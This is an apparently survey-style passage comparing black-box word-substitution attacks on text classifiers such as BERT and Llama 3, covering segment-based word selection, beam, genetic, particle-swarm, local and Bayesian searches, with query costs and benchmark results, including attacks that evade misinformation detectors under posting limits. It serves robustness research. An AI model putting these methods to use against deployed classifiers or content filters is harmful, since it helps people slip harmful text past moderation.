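Attackers without access to gradients can save queries by deleting many words at once. Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, split the text in half and query the classifier with each half removed. They keep the half whose removal lowers the true label's probability more, split it again, and continue until one word remains. Each split takes two queries, so finding the first word in a text of n words takes about

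2 × log₂(n) queries.

BinarySelect took an average of 17 queries to find a word in an IMDB review, while deletion ranking, which both this paper and its successor call GreedySelect, took 231. An attack with a budget of only 100 queries would therefore run out while ranking the words of an average IMDB review by deletion, before it tested any substitutes.

BinarySelect stores the scores in a tree and starts its next search from the unexplored segment with the largest drop. Finding ten words in an IMDB review took 57 queries on average. On AG News, where the texts are much shorter, it took 36, compared with 40 for deletion ranking. If an attack needs every word, BinarySelect takes almost twice as many queries as deletion ranking, because it scores the larger segments as well as the single words.

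BinarySelect can also pick the wrong word. Suppose a positive review contains "brilliant" and "boring" in the same half. Removing that half takes out evidence for both labels, so the probability may hardly move, and the search goes into the other half. The top word from deletion ranking was missing from BinarySelect's first ten words in 583 of 1,000 IMDB reviews and 255 of 1,000 AG News texts. Ten random words missed it in 921 and 647 texts respectively, so BinarySelect does find useful information. Deletion ranking is not always right either, so a better test is how well an attack works with each method.

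Ghosh and Rusert ran that test with WordNet synonyms as candidates and a limit of 15 changed words. The success rates against BERT below are calculated from their accuracy figures.

| Dataset | Deletion ranking: success, queries | BinarySelect: success, queries |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 53%, 222 | 47%, 150 |
| IMDB | 44%, 317 | 28%, 173 |
| AG News | 37%, 125 | 35%, 127 |

The abstract of the BinarySelect paper highlights the Yelp result, where the method saves a third of the queries with a small drop in attack success. On IMDB it saves more queries but the drop is also larger, and on AG News it saves none.

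Without a limit on changes, BinarySelect loses its advantage even on long reviews. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, it used 526 queries per IMDB review, while deletion ranking used 407 with almost the same success. Ghosh and Rusert calculated that an attacker who knew in advance how many words had to be changed could choose the better method for each review and use only 341 queries per review. They tried to predict this from the classifier's confidence in the original text, but attacks using that prediction took at least 419 queries per review, more than always using deletion ranking.

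Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, combine the two methods within one text. Hybrid Select splits the text into N segments, then splits the most influential one again. When a segment is short enough, usually 10% of the text, it switches to deleting single words. A sentence-level version uses whole sentences as its first segments, so it does not cut them in the middle. For a review with ten sentences, it might use ten queries to find the most influential sentence and 18 more to rank that sentence's 18 words.

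Dynamic Select instead chooses N from the length of the text. It learns the best N for each range of lengths by attacking a separate set of texts, which also uses queries. On IMDB, it chose three segments for reviews of up to 600 words. Belde and colleagues also tested a combination of Dynamic and Hybrid Select.

The table shows their results on IMDB with no limit on the number of changed words. Llama 3 is a large language model that Meta released in 2024. The query counts are averages over successful attacks only.

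| Method | DistilBERT: success, queries, words changed | Llama 3: success, queries, words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion ranking | 99%, 425, 7% | 98%, 430, 7% |
| BinarySelect | 98%, 484, 9% | 98%, 547, 10% |
| Hybrid, N = 3 | 98%, 392, 8% | 100%, 427, 10% |
| Sentence-level Hybrid, N = 3 | 98%, 362, 9% | 97%, 454, 10% |
| Dynamic | 98%, 456, 8% | 98%, 497, 9% |
| Dynamic and Hybrid | 99%, 395, 8% | 98%, 415, 9% |

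Belde and colleagues illustrate their largest saving, about a quarter, with DistilBERT, where sentence-level Hybrid used 362 queries and BinarySelect used 484. But BinarySelect used more queries than deletion ranking, and Hybrid's saving against deletion ranking was 15%. On Llama 3, sentence-level Hybrid used 6% more queries than deletion ranking, and the best method in the table saved only 3%.

The segment methods also changed more words than deletion ranking, probably because the words they found were less influential. This matters much more when the number of edits is limited. When Belde and colleagues allowed at most 15 changes per review, deletion ranking succeeded against DistilBERT 56% of the time with an average of 279 queries. Sentence-level Hybrid succeeded 41% of the time with 128 queries, and combining Dynamic and Hybrid gave the same success rate with 90. Accepting this lower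 success rate may be reasonable when queries are scarce, but not when the main aim is to change few words. PWWS, at the other extreme, changed only 5% of the words but used 1,498 queries in a separate comparison on DistilBERT without the edit limit. Sentence-level Hybrid changed 9% with 362 queries.

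## Searches that revise earlier choices

Full greedy search and ranked search never return to a word once they have changed it. In "I love this movie", either can replace "love" with "like" and then never test "favor" together with "picture". Other searches keep several altered texts or undo changes that no longer help. They usually succeed more often than ranked search, but many also test far more texts, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from revising choices.

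### Beam search

Beam search works like full greedy search, except that it keeps several texts after each round instead of one. In each round, the attacker makes every possible single change to each kept text, scores the results and keeps the best b, where b is the beam width.

The film example shows what a wider beam can do. With b = 2, the first round keeps "I like this movie" (0.30) and "I love this film" (0.25). The second round reaches "I favor this film" at 0.45 and then runs out of words to change. With b = 3, the first round also keeps "I favor this movie" (0.20), and the second finds "I favor this picture" at 0.60. (The earlier version that went through the positions in order needed a width of only two, because "film" was not yet competing for a place when it chose between "like" and "favor".)

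In the version of beam search that Yoo and colleagues tested, each word can change only once, so the search can't undo a substitution. It keeps several candidate texts and uses later scores to choose between them.

Beam search takes more queries than greedy search. For four changes to a 20-word text with ten candidates per word, full greedy search takes up to 740 queries, and beam search with a beam width b of 8 takes up to 4,520. Widening the beam also brings diminishing gains. Against BERT on short film reviews, with WordNet candidates, Yoo and colleagues measured a success rate of 59.4% with 69 queries for b = 1, 64.6% with 170 queries for b = 4, and 65.8% with 303 queries for b = 8.

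### The genetic algorithm

Alzantot and colleagues keep a population of 60 altered texts and combine them. Their basic operation, Perturb, picks a random word, favouring words with many close neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors. A language model narrows the chosen word's neighbours down to the four that best fit the context. Perturb then queries the victim model with each of the four and keeps the one that most raises the target label's probability.

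The full search has five steps:

1. Apply Perturb to the original text 60 times to make the first generation.
2. Score each text by the probability of the target label, and stop if the best one receives that label.
3. Copy the best text unchanged into the next generation.
4. Fill the other 59 places with "children". For each child, draw two parents with probability proportional to their scores, and take every word at random from one parent or the other.
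5. Apply Perturb once to each child and return to step 2, for at most 20 generations.

In the film example, the first generation can contain only "I like this movie" and "I love this film", because Perturb keeps the best candidate at whichever position it picks. If it later picks "love" in "I love this film", it chooses "favor", which works better there than "like". Crossing "I favor this film" with "I like this movie" can then produce "I favor this movie", which restores the original word "movie". Perturb can then try both candidates for "movie" and find "picture". Crossing two texts can therefore undo a change, although the algorithm has no separate step for this.

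Each use of Perturb takes up to four queries, so the whole search can take almost 5,000. On film reviews of up to 100 words, the search succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words. Repeating Perturb on a single text succeeded 52% of the time and changed 19% of the words. This comparison shows that using a population works better than changing randomly chosen words in one text, but it provides little evidence about how a population compares with ranked search, which ranks words instead of choosing them at random.

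Researchers still use genetic searches. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* presents one called GAversary and contrasts it with an earlier genetic attack that picked the words to replace by their influence instead of leaving the choice to the search. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) uses an algorithm like that of Alzantot and colleagues to test whether explanations of a model's predictions stay stable when the text changes slightly. Even with only ten texts and ten generations, the genetic search took about 250% more time per example than greedy search.

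### Particle swarm search

Particle swarm optimisation is modelled on flocks of birds. In the version by Zang and colleagues, each of 60 "particles" is an altered text that starts with one random substitution. The program records the best text each particle has reached so far and the best text reached by any particle.

In each of up to 20 iterations, a particle may move towards its own best text and then towards the best text of the whole swarm. The chance of the first move falls from 80% to 20% during the search, while the chance of the second rises from 20% to 80%, so the particles explore separately at first and gather around the best text later. A particle moves by copying some words from the better text. If that text has the original word where the particle has a substitute, copying the word undoes the substitution.

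A number called the velocity, v, sets the chance of copying each word. The update rule is

new v = ω × old v + (1 − ω) × [I(own best, current) + I(swarm best, current)].

Here I is 1 if the two texts have the same word at that position and −1 if they differ, and ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The chance of copying the word is 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

The signs in this rule look reversed. Suppose v starts at 0 and ω is 0.8. A word that already matches both best texts gets v = 0.4 and a 60% chance of being copied, though copying it changes nothing. A word that differs from both gets v = −0.4 and a 40% chance, which repeated updates push down towards 12%. The rule therefore makes the swarm's intended moves less likely. Swapping the two values of I would fix this.

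After a particle moves, the search may also make a random substitution in it. The probability of this is 1 minus twice the share of words already changed, so it is 80% when 10% of the words have changed and zero once half have.

With WordNet candidates, particle swarm search had the highest success rate against BERT on all three of Zang and colleagues' datasets.

| Dataset | PWWS's search | Genetic algorithm | Particle swarm |
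|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 73.0% | 92.9% | 96.2% |
| SST-2 | 64.6% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| SNLI | 52.7% | 56.0% | 62.6% |

The published results with HowNet candidates are less reliable. The six success rates listed for the genetic algorithm with HowNet are identical to those for particle swarm search with word vectors, probably because of a copying error.

Particle swarm search can take very many queries. In the implementation by Yoo and colleagues, each random substitution is drawn only after scoring every possible single change to the particle. For a 20-word text with ten candidates per word, this takes up to 200 queries per particle, or 12,000 per iteration for the swarm.

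### Local search by insertion, deletion and exchange

Liu and colleagues keep only one text but let the search reverse its decisions. At each step, it considers three kinds of change:

- **Insertion** replaces an original word with a candidate.
- **Deletion** puts an original word back.
- **Exchange** replaces one candidate with another at the same position.

The search makes whichever change raises the score most and stops when the label flips or no change helps. If only insertions were allowed, it would be full greedy search.

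The table follows the search through the film example. It counts only texts that the search has not already scored.

| Change | Resulting text | Score | New queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert "like" | I like this movie | 0.30 | 4 |
| Insert "film" | I like this film | 0.40 | 2 |
| Exchange "like" for "favor" | I favor this film | 0.45 | 1 |
| Exchange "film" for "picture" | I favor this picture | 0.60 | 1 |

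Greedy search would stop at 0.40 after the second step, but local search reaches the best text after two exchanges. This is a weak demonstration because local search has by then queried all eight altered texts, and querying them in any order would have found the same text.

The savings appear in larger spaces. A 20-word text with ten candidates per word always has exactly 200 neighbours that differ from it in one word. After each step, the search already knows the scores for the position it has just changed, so it needs at most 190 new queries. Four steps take up to 770, only 30 more than full greedy search. Being able to revise a choice therefore adds very little to the cost of a step, although the search may take more steps. (The published pseudocode would also allow an exchange between two positions, such as restoring "love" while changing "movie". The worked example and the stated query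 count fit the one-word version described here.)

Local search can still get stuck. If "I favor this film" scored 0.35 instead of 0.45, no single change to "I like this film" would improve it, and the search would stop at 0.40. It would have to change "like" and "film" at once to reach "I favor this picture". Two label-only attacks from 2026 try to find such combinations. Guo and colleagues sample whole combinations of positions, and Liang and colleagues look for groups of words that jointly keep the prediction from changing.

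### What a local optimum guarantees

A text is a local optimum if no insertion, deletion or exchange can improve it. Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse such a text can be than the best one, and they describe it as the first guarantee for this problem in general cases. However, the bound is uninformative for almost any real text because of how they score sets that break the partition constraint.

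The bound relies on the submodularity index, the worst-case difference between the sum of the individual gains and the joint gain. For a set L and a number k, the index λ(L, k) is the smallest value of

Σ [F(A ∪ {x}) − F(A)] − [F(A ∪ X) − F(A)],

where the sum runs over the elements x of X. The set A can be any subset of L, and X can be any set of at most k elements outside A.

Let S be a local optimum, C the best allowed set and V ∖ S the set of all candidates that S leaves out. The theorem states that

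2F(S) + F(V ∖ S) ≥ F(C) + max{ξ λ(V, 2), δ λ(V, 2) + λ(S, |C ∖ S|)}.

The whole numbers ξ and δ depend on the sizes of the sets and grow with the number of candidates. If F is submodular, the negative terms disappear and two corollaries follow. First, either S or V ∖ S reaches at least a third of the best score. Second, S alone reaches at least half if some position has three or more candidates. V ∖ S then contains two candidates for the same position, which breaks the partition constraint, and Liu and colleagues give every such set the value 0.

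That rule makes the second corollary useless. As already described, when one position has three candidates, adding the third to a set containing one of the others lowers a positive score to 0, while adding it to a set containing both leaves the score unchanged, so F is not submodular. A softmax probability is always above 0, so no attack on one can meet both of the corollary's conditions.

The first corollary has almost the same problem, since two positions with two candidates each are enough for a counterexample. In the film example, adding "like" to {favor, picture} lowers the value by 0.60, but adding it to {favor, film, picture} leaves the value unchanged.

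The general theorem does not require submodularity, so it remains true, but the zero values make it uninformative too. Starting from {favor, picture}, adding "like", "film" or both lowers the score by 0.60. The index is therefore −1.20 + 0.60 = −0.60. If the search has found the best text, ξ and δ are both 4, and the right-hand side is 0.60 − 2.40 = −1.80. Scores are never negative, so the theorem gives no information about how good the text is. The same thing happens whenever the words changed in the best text have at least two unused candidates between them, as long as the search has changed at least one word and some candidate is in neither S nor C.

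Liu and colleagues report a lower bound close to 0.5 for one SST-2 sentence, for which they scored every possible text. They presumably calculated the index only over allowed sets. This is not enough for the proof, which also uses the values of sets such as S ∪ C, and these normally break the constraint.

A guarantee of one half survives under a different assumption. Suppose it is possible to give the forbidden sets other values, so that F is monotone and submodular on all sets and F(∅) = 0. This works for the simplified convolutional network with one-word windows. The proof is then almost the same as for greedy search. Exchanging a substitute in S for the best set's choice at that position does not help, so by diminishing returns all the best set's substitutes together add at most F(S) to S:

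F(C) ≤ F(S ∪ C) ≤ 2F(S).

Greedy search has the same guarantee under the same assumption, so revising choices does not improve this worst-case bound. Without such an assumption, local search may find nothing. It stops at the original text if each substitution on its own lowers the score, even if some pair of substitutions would flip the label.

### Local search in 26 comparisons

Liu and colleagues replaced the search in five existing attacks with local search and left the candidate substitutions unchanged. They made 26 comparisons, 18 on sentiment, topic and entailment classifiers and 8 on question answering and translation. Local search had the higher success rate in 25 of them. The exception was BERT on IMDB, where particle swarm search was ahead by 0.6 percentage points.

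| Victim model and dataset | Original search | Original: success, queries | Local search: success, queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | Particle swarm | 89.4%, 1,642 | 89.6%, 344 |
| BERT, IMDB | Particle swarm | 94.8%, 5,375 | 94.2%, 4,332 |
| BERT, SNLI | Particle swarm | 76.4%, 2,151 | 76.4%, 233 |
| LSTM, IMDB | Genetic | 94.6%, 2,257 | 99.3%, 665 |
| BERT, MR | TextFooler's ranked search | 78.6%, 128 | 92.9%, 614 |

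Local search cuts queries at least tenfold in only two of the paper's eight comparisons with genetic or particle swarm search. The reduction is 9.2-fold in a third comparison and ranges from 1.2-fold to 4.8-fold in the other five. These figures don't support the abstract's claim that local search usually cuts queries by an order of magnitude, or the text's claim that it does so in six of the eight comparisons. The savings are still large on short texts, where local search matches the success of particle swarm search with a small fraction of the queries.

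Local search succeeds more often than ranked search but uses more queries. On MR, its success rate was 14 points higher, but it used almost five times as many queries. Ranked search stops once it has gone through all the words, so these figures don't show how well ranked search could have done with another 486 queries.

The most informative test, in an appendix, compares local search with full greedy search, which is the same search restricted to insertions.

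| Victim model and dataset | Full greedy: success, queries | Local search: success, queries |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 99.8%, 2,103 | 99.9%, 2,220 |
| BERT, IMDB | 91.2%, 3,967 | 94.2%, 4,332 |
| BiLSTM, SST-2 | 93.6%, 257 | 94.1%, 295 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 88.7%, 266 | 88.9%, 343 |
| BiLSTM, SNLI | 74.5%, 173 | 74.7%, 246 |
| BERT, SNLI | 75.8%, 174 | 76.4%, 233 |

(A BiLSTM is an LSTM that reads the text in both directions. The success rate for BERT on SST-2 differs slightly between the paper's two tables.)

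Deletion and exchange added 3 points on IMDB with BERT and less than 1 point everywhere else. Most of the advantage over particle swarm search therefore comes from testing each possible single change and taking the best, which greedy search also does. Cases like the film example, where an early choice blocks a successful attack, seem fairly rare with these candidates.

### Searching for fewer changes at the same time

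Undoing changes is also useful after the label has flipped, because some of the earlier substitutions may no longer be necessary. Local search stops before it can check for these. HydraText, the attack presented in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, uses the same three kinds of change, but its two main objectives are to fool the classifier and to change as few words as possible. It uses similarity to the original text only to break ties.

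The score for fooling the classifier is one minus the true label's probability, or exactly 1 once the label changes. One text dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. HydraText starts with the original text and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random text from the population.
2. Make three new versions of it, using one random insertion, one deletion and one exchange.
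3. Add each version that no existing text dominates, and remove the texts that are no better than it on either objective.

As a result, the population contains at most one text for each number of changed words. In the film example, it might contain the original (0.10), "I like this movie" (0.30) and "I like this film" (0.40). An exchange can produce "I favor this film", which replaces "I like this film", and another can produce "I favor this picture", which flips the label. The texts with fewer changes stay in the population, so the search can keep looking for a successful attack that changes only one word, although none exists in this example.

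The fairest comparison for HydraText is with particle swarm search, because both attacks used HowNet candidates. Against BERT on AG News, HydraText succeeded 75.0% of the time with 1,357 queries and changed 11.7% of the words. Particle swarm search succeeded 66.4% of the time with 5,126 queries and changed 13.6%. On MR, the two attacks changed nearly the same share of words (10.8% and 11.2%), but five volunteers gave the original label to 78% of HydraText's altered reviews and 67% of those from particle swarm search. Which changes the search keeps may therefore matter more here than how many it makes.

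*SEP-Attack* (2026) deliberately goes over the edit limit and then undoes some of the changes. It is a transfer-based attack, so it prepares the altered text on other models with the aim of also fooling the victim. It replaces words in order of importance until the text is well past the limit. It then tests the effect of restoring each original word, restores the one whose replacement contributes least to the attack, and recalculates all the scores, repeating this until the text is within the limit. Because it measures each change while many others are in place, it can keep a replacement for a word that looked unimportant in the original text.

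### Predicting scores with a surrogate model

Lee and colleagues use extra computation to reduce the number of queries. Their attack applies Bayesian optimisation, building a statistical model of the victim, called a surrogate, from the results of earlier queries. The surrogate predicts the score margin of any untested text and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The attacker can make thousands of these predictions without querying the victim, then send it only the most promising texts.

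The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar texts have similar scores. It measures the similarity of two texts by starting with a constant and multiplying it by

exp(−1/βᵢ)

for every position i where their words differ. The number βᵢ shows how much the position matters. If βᵢ is 0.5, a different word there reduces the similarity to 14% of what it was, so the surrogate expects that the score could change a lot. If βᵢ is 10, the similarity stays at 90%. The program estimates these numbers from the scores it has collected and updates them during the search. A deletion ranking, by contrast, reflects only the original text.

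This measure treats all the words at a position as equally different from one another. A query with "film" therefore helps the surrogate estimate how much the position matters, but the surrogate does not reflect that "picture" is closer in meaning to "film" than some other candidate is.

To choose the next query, the attack calculates each candidate text's expected improvement, the average amount by which the text would beat the best margin so far, counting any worse result as zero. Suppose the best margin is −1. A text with a predicted margin of −1 and almost no uncertainty has an expected improvement of about 0. A text with a predicted margin of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 2 has an expected improvement of 0.57, so the attack would query the second text despite its lower predicted margin.

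The attack considers texts that differ from the current best text in one word, either by adding a substitute, swapping one substitute for another or restoring the original word. It sends these texts to the classifier in batches, avoiding texts that are too similar to each other. In one test, against an LSTM on AG News, these varied batches succeeded 83.2% of the time with 86 queries, while batches of the texts with the highest expected improvement succeeded 74.3% of the time with 127. These results exclude the final step described below.

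The attack takes two shortcuts on long texts. It divides the text into blocks of neighbouring words and works on one block at a time, starting with the block whose deletion changes the score most. It also limits the number of past texts used to fit the surrogate, because computing time grows with the cube of that number, and it chooses texts that differ as much as possible.

Once the label flips, the attack takes a final step: it searches near the successful text for another that also flips the label but changes fewer words. Each time it finds one, it restarts the search from there with a new allowance of queries. It stops when it uses up an allowance without finding one.

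The table shows results against BERT. Each row uses the same candidates for both attacks.

| Dataset and candidates | Other attack | Other attack: success, words changed, queries | Bayesian attack: success, words changed, queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, WordNet | PWWS | 57.1%, 18.3%, 367 | 77.4%, 17.8%, 217 |
| AG News, word vectors | TextFooler | 84.7%, 24.9%, 346 | 96.0%, 18.9%, 154 |
| IMDB, WordNet | PWWS | 97.6%, 4.5%, 1,672 | 99.6%, 4.1%, 449 |
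| IMDB, WordNet | Attention with hashing | 96.3%, 5.3%, 557 | 98.9%, 4.8%, 372 |
| IMDB, HowNet | Particle swarm | 100%, 3.8%, 113,343 | 100%, 3.3%, 352 |

In the first row, the two attacks change almost the same share of words, but the Bayesian attack also succeeds on harder texts, which raises its average. On the 262 texts that both attacks altered successfully, the Bayesian attack changed 14.0% of the words with 154 queries, while PWWS changed 17.8% with 311.

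The attack uses a large part of its queries in the final step, which removes changes. Without that step, it needed only 124 queries instead of 217 on AG News with WordNet candidates, and 25 instead of 94 on MR. An attacker who cares only about flipping the label could therefore save even more queries by skipping it.

The particle swarm query count for IMDB is about 21 times the one Liu and colleagues reported for the same victim model and candidate source. They left out reviews of more than 100 words, which probably explains part of the gap. Query counts from different papers are therefore not interchangeable.

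### Reusing queries from earlier texts

The Bayesian attack starts over with each new text, but an attacker with many texts can also learn from one to the next. *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) saves queries by skipping candidates that had little effect in earlier texts. Like TextFooler, it ranks words by the effect of deleting them and changes each one only once, so it doesn't revise its choices.

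The attack keeps a table of how much each replacement lowered the true label's probability in the past. If it has often replaced "terrible" in negative reviews, for example, it has a list of past drops for "horrific", "awful" and every other candidate. When "terrible" appears again, the attack sorts the candidates by their average drop and picks one about 30% of the way down the list as a benchmark. It then queries only those candidates that pass a statistical test, Welch's t-test, for having a larger effect than the benchmark:

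t = (average drop for the candidate − average drop for the benchmark) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).

Here s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the two sets of drops, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of past observations. Suppose "horrific" lowered the probability by 0.12 on average and the benchmark by 0.04, each over nine texts with a standard deviation of 0.06. Then t is 2.8, above the threshold of about 0.5 that the default settings imply, so the attack tries "horrific" again.

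Across nine pairings of dataset and victim model, BufferSearch used 32.6% fewer queries than TextFooler on average. The savings ranged from 22% to 47% and were largest on the short MR reviews. Against BERT on MR, BufferSearch used 86 queries and TextFooler used 145, while the model's accuracy under attack was 10.5% with BufferSearch and 9.5% with TextFooler. Deletion ranking still takes one query per word, which limits the savings on long texts. Lv and colleagues point out that ways of ranking words with fewer queries would complement their method. The segment-based selection by Belde and colleagues is a later example.

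The table of past results helps only an attacker who has already altered many texts for the same classifier. Lv and colleagues built it from between 1,000 and 10,000 texts and found that 10,000 worked only slightly better than 1,000, so 1,000 texts already provide most of the benefit. Someone testing a model on a large dataset collects these results anyway, but an attacker trying to get a single message past a filter would have to test every candidate.

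## Comparing search methods at the same query budget

An attack can succeed more often because it searches better, accepts looser substitutes or sends more queries. Yoo and colleagues complain that new searches often come with new candidate sets. They point out that Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with the genetic algorithm although the two attacks filter their texts differently. Another 2019 paper claimed to beat the genetic algorithm after dropping every filter meant to preserve meaning. In *Benchmarking Search Algorithms for Generating NLP Adversarial Examples*, the developers of TextAttack advise users not to compare the package's ready-made attacks directly, because those attacks also differ in which substitutes they allow.

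A fair comparison gives every search the same candidates, filters and edit limit, then compares success rates at the same number of queries.

### Ten searches in three search spaces

Yoo and colleagues tested full greedy search, beam search with widths of 4 and 8, the genetic algorithm, particle swarm search, and ranked search with five different word orders. They ran each with candidates from counter-fitted word vectors, from HowNet and from WordNet. In all three search spaces, a substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the altered text had to have a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original text. The word-vector space also required a cosine of at least 0.9 between the substitute and the original word. No search could change a word twice.

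The original genetic and particle swarm searches could combine two texts that passed the filters into one that failed them, so they had a slightly larger search space than the other methods. Yoo and colleagues removed this difference by applying the filters to the combined texts too.

The experiments cover BERT and an LSTM on Yelp and MR, and BERT alone on SNLI. Each of these five pairs of model and dataset is tested with three sources of candidate words, which makes 15 settings. The table shows the results for BERT on Yelp with no limit on queries. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

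| Search | Word vectors: success, queries | HowNet: success, queries | WordNet: success, queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked, random order | 29.9%, 61 | 72.3%, 279 | 53.9%, 118 |
| Ranked by gradient | 33.2%, 55 | 77.6%, 189 | 53.7%, 94 |
| Ranked by unknown token | 33.2%, 187 | 92.3%, 344 | 55.3%, 232 |
| Ranked by deletion | 33.7%, 189 | 91.9%, 364 | 54.3%, 238 |
| PWWS | 35.3%, 259 | 95.1%, 1,300 | 58.2%, 395 |
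| Genetic algorithm | 37.6%, 5,098 | 89.3%, 11,015 | 62.1%, 8,257 |
| Full greedy | 39.5%, 810 | 93.2%, 3,668 | 63.2%, 1,480 |
| Beam, width 4 | 42.0%, 2,857 | 95.0%, 10,766 | 65.9%, 5,033 |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7%, 5,546 | 95.6%, 19,810 | 67.3%, 9,674 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2%, 20,279 | 96.6%, 62,346 | 74.9%, 28,971 |

The choice of candidate words affects the success rate far more than the choice of search method. Switching greedy search from word vectors to HowNet raised its success rate from 39.5% to 93.2%. With word vectors, the best search beat the worst by 17 points and used more than 300 times as many queries. Changing words in random order with HowNet candidates succeeded 72.3% of the time, compared with 47.2% for particle swarm search with word vectors, so a researcher who compared these two results could appear to have found a better search method. Part of the gain from HowNet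 probably comes from differences in filtering, because the HowNet space has no limit on word similarity. Some of the extra successes may also be texts whose meaning has changed.

In each of the 15 settings, either particle swarm search or beam search with width 8 had the highest success rate or tied for it. Particle swarm search led this beam search by 1.2 points on average and used about six times as many queries, leaving out one extreme setting. Almost all of that lead comes from Yelp, where it averaged 2.8 points. On the shorter texts it averaged 0.1 points, equivalent to less than one of the 500 MR reviews.

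Two well-known searches did worse in the benchmark. PWWS used more queries than full greedy search in 8 of the 15 settings and had a higher success rate in only two. The genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search with width 8 in 11 settings and had a higher success rate in one.

Yoo and colleagues also compared the altered texts, using only originals for which every search had fooled the classifier. On Yelp with BERT and word vectors, beam search with width 8 changed 3.2% of the words, while particle swarm search and deletion ranking each changed about 7%. The benchmark did not limit how many words a search could change. A strict limit would probably have reduced the success rates of particle swarm search and deletion ranking more than that of beam search.

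### Where the curves cross

These success rates come from searches that ran to the end, so they don't show which search is best for an attacker with, say, 300 queries. To compare searches at the same budget, researchers plot the share of texts on which each attack fools the classifier within a given number of queries. One run without a query limit gives an attack's whole curve if the program records how many queries it had made when each label flipped, and if the attack would make the same choices under a smaller budget.

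Yoo and colleagues drew these curves for budgets of up to 20,000 queries on Yelp and 3,000 on MR and SNLI. On Yelp and MR, the ranked searches rise first. Full greedy search and beam search pass them at larger budgets, and the genetic algorithm and particle swarm search lag behind. Random order and gradient ranking do better than deletion ranking at the smallest budgets, because they don't need a query for each word before they start, but deletion ranking then passes random order.

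The curves cross because ranked search stops once it has gone through all the words, so a larger budget doesn't improve its results. Full greedy search starts slowly but chooses each change from a wider selection.

Ivgi and Berant found a similar pattern in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021). IMDB reviews in their search space had an average of 97 replaceable words with 3.6 candidates each, so full greedy search takes about 350 queries per change. A budget of 1,000 queries covers fewer than three changes. Their own search first hides each replaceable word to choose a position, then tests the candidates there, which takes about 101 queries per change. It also keeps the texts it has already scored and always continues from the best one, so it can return to an earlier text when further changes to the current one don't help.

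TextFooler led at first but levelled off, and the new search passed it after a few hundred queries. With a budget of 2,000 queries, BERT's accuracy on IMDB fell to 49.9% under the new search, 54.1% under the genetic algorithm, 70.2% under TextFooler and 73.1% under random sampling from the search space. When Ivgi and Berant switched to TextFooler's looser search space and removed the limits on queries and changes, both TextFooler and the new search succeeded nearly 100% of the time, so a comparison in that space would have hidden the difference between them.

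### When ranking does not pay

On SNLI, ranked search often wastes queries. The table shows BERT on the two datasets with short texts.

| Dataset and candidates | Deletion ranking: success, queries | Full greedy: success, queries |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, word vectors | 18.5%, 22 | 19.8%, 7 |
| SNLI, WordNet | 46.7%, 30 | 49.6%, 19 |
| SNLI, HowNet | 84.8%, 47 | 87.3%, 77 |
| MR, word vectors | 17.0%, 29 | 20.6%, 35 |
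| MR, WordNet | 54.0%, 40 | 59.4%, 69 |
| MR, HowNet | 53.6%, 59 | 78.6%, 214 |

Suppose the filters leave only 12 candidate substitutions for a 20-word text, and one substitution is enough to flip the label. Greedy search needs at most 12 queries, but deletion ranking needs at least 21, because it first spends 20 queries deleting each word in turn. With ten candidates per word, greedy search needs 200 queries and deletion ranking may need only 30.

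Ranking words saves queries when candidate substitutions clearly outnumber the words in the text or when the attack needs many changes. Short texts usually need few changes, so the saving there depends largely on the number of candidates. On SNLI, deletion ranking used fewer queries than greedy search only with HowNet, which supplies the most candidates.

Ranking also fails when a text is long and the budget is small. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) allowed 50 queries per text in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, because they estimated that social media sites let a user post between 10 and 100 times a day. They ran BERT-Attack in its usual form, which ranks the words first, and in a version that takes the words in random order. Both versions use the same candidates, so the comparison isolates the effect of ranking. The victim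 in this table is BERT.

| Task | Average words | Labels changed, ranked | Labels changed, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 30.9% | 16.8% |
| Rumours | 320 | 5.3% | 6.3% |
| Partisan news | 709 | 0% | 11.0% |

For the news articles, the ranked version used all 50 queries on every text and never changed a label. For fact-checking, the ranking took most of the budget but still almost doubled the success rate. An attacker with a small budget therefore has to check each text's length before deciding whether to rank its words.

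### Whether these benchmarks can tell searches apart

Berger and colleagues doubt that much can be learned about search from such tests. In *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021), they added a search that estimates gradients from differences in scores, along with heuristics that replace a word with a random neighbour, its closest neighbour or its farthest allowed neighbour. The heuristics do not query the classifier to choose between substitutes. Under strict filters, the gradient-based search brought no improvement, while the heuristics still fooled the classifier on a substantial share of texts. Without filters, the heuristics almost always succeeded, with about a tenth of the queries. They conclude that the tasks are too easy and the constraints too strict for meaningful research on search.

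Strict filters can leave few candidate texts to search, especially when the original text is short. Ivgi and Berant estimated that their search space contained an average of only about 28 possible texts per SST-2 sentence, few enough for an attacker to test them all.

This criticism fits some of the results from Yoo and colleagues better than others. Against BERT on MR with word vectors, all ten searches had success rates between 17.0% and 21.8%. On Yelp with HowNet, eight of the ten reached at least 89%. On Yelp with WordNet, however, success rates ranged from 53.7% to 74.9%. A benchmark seems to separate searches best when a successful text exists in the search space for most inputs but is hard to find.

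### Large language models as victims

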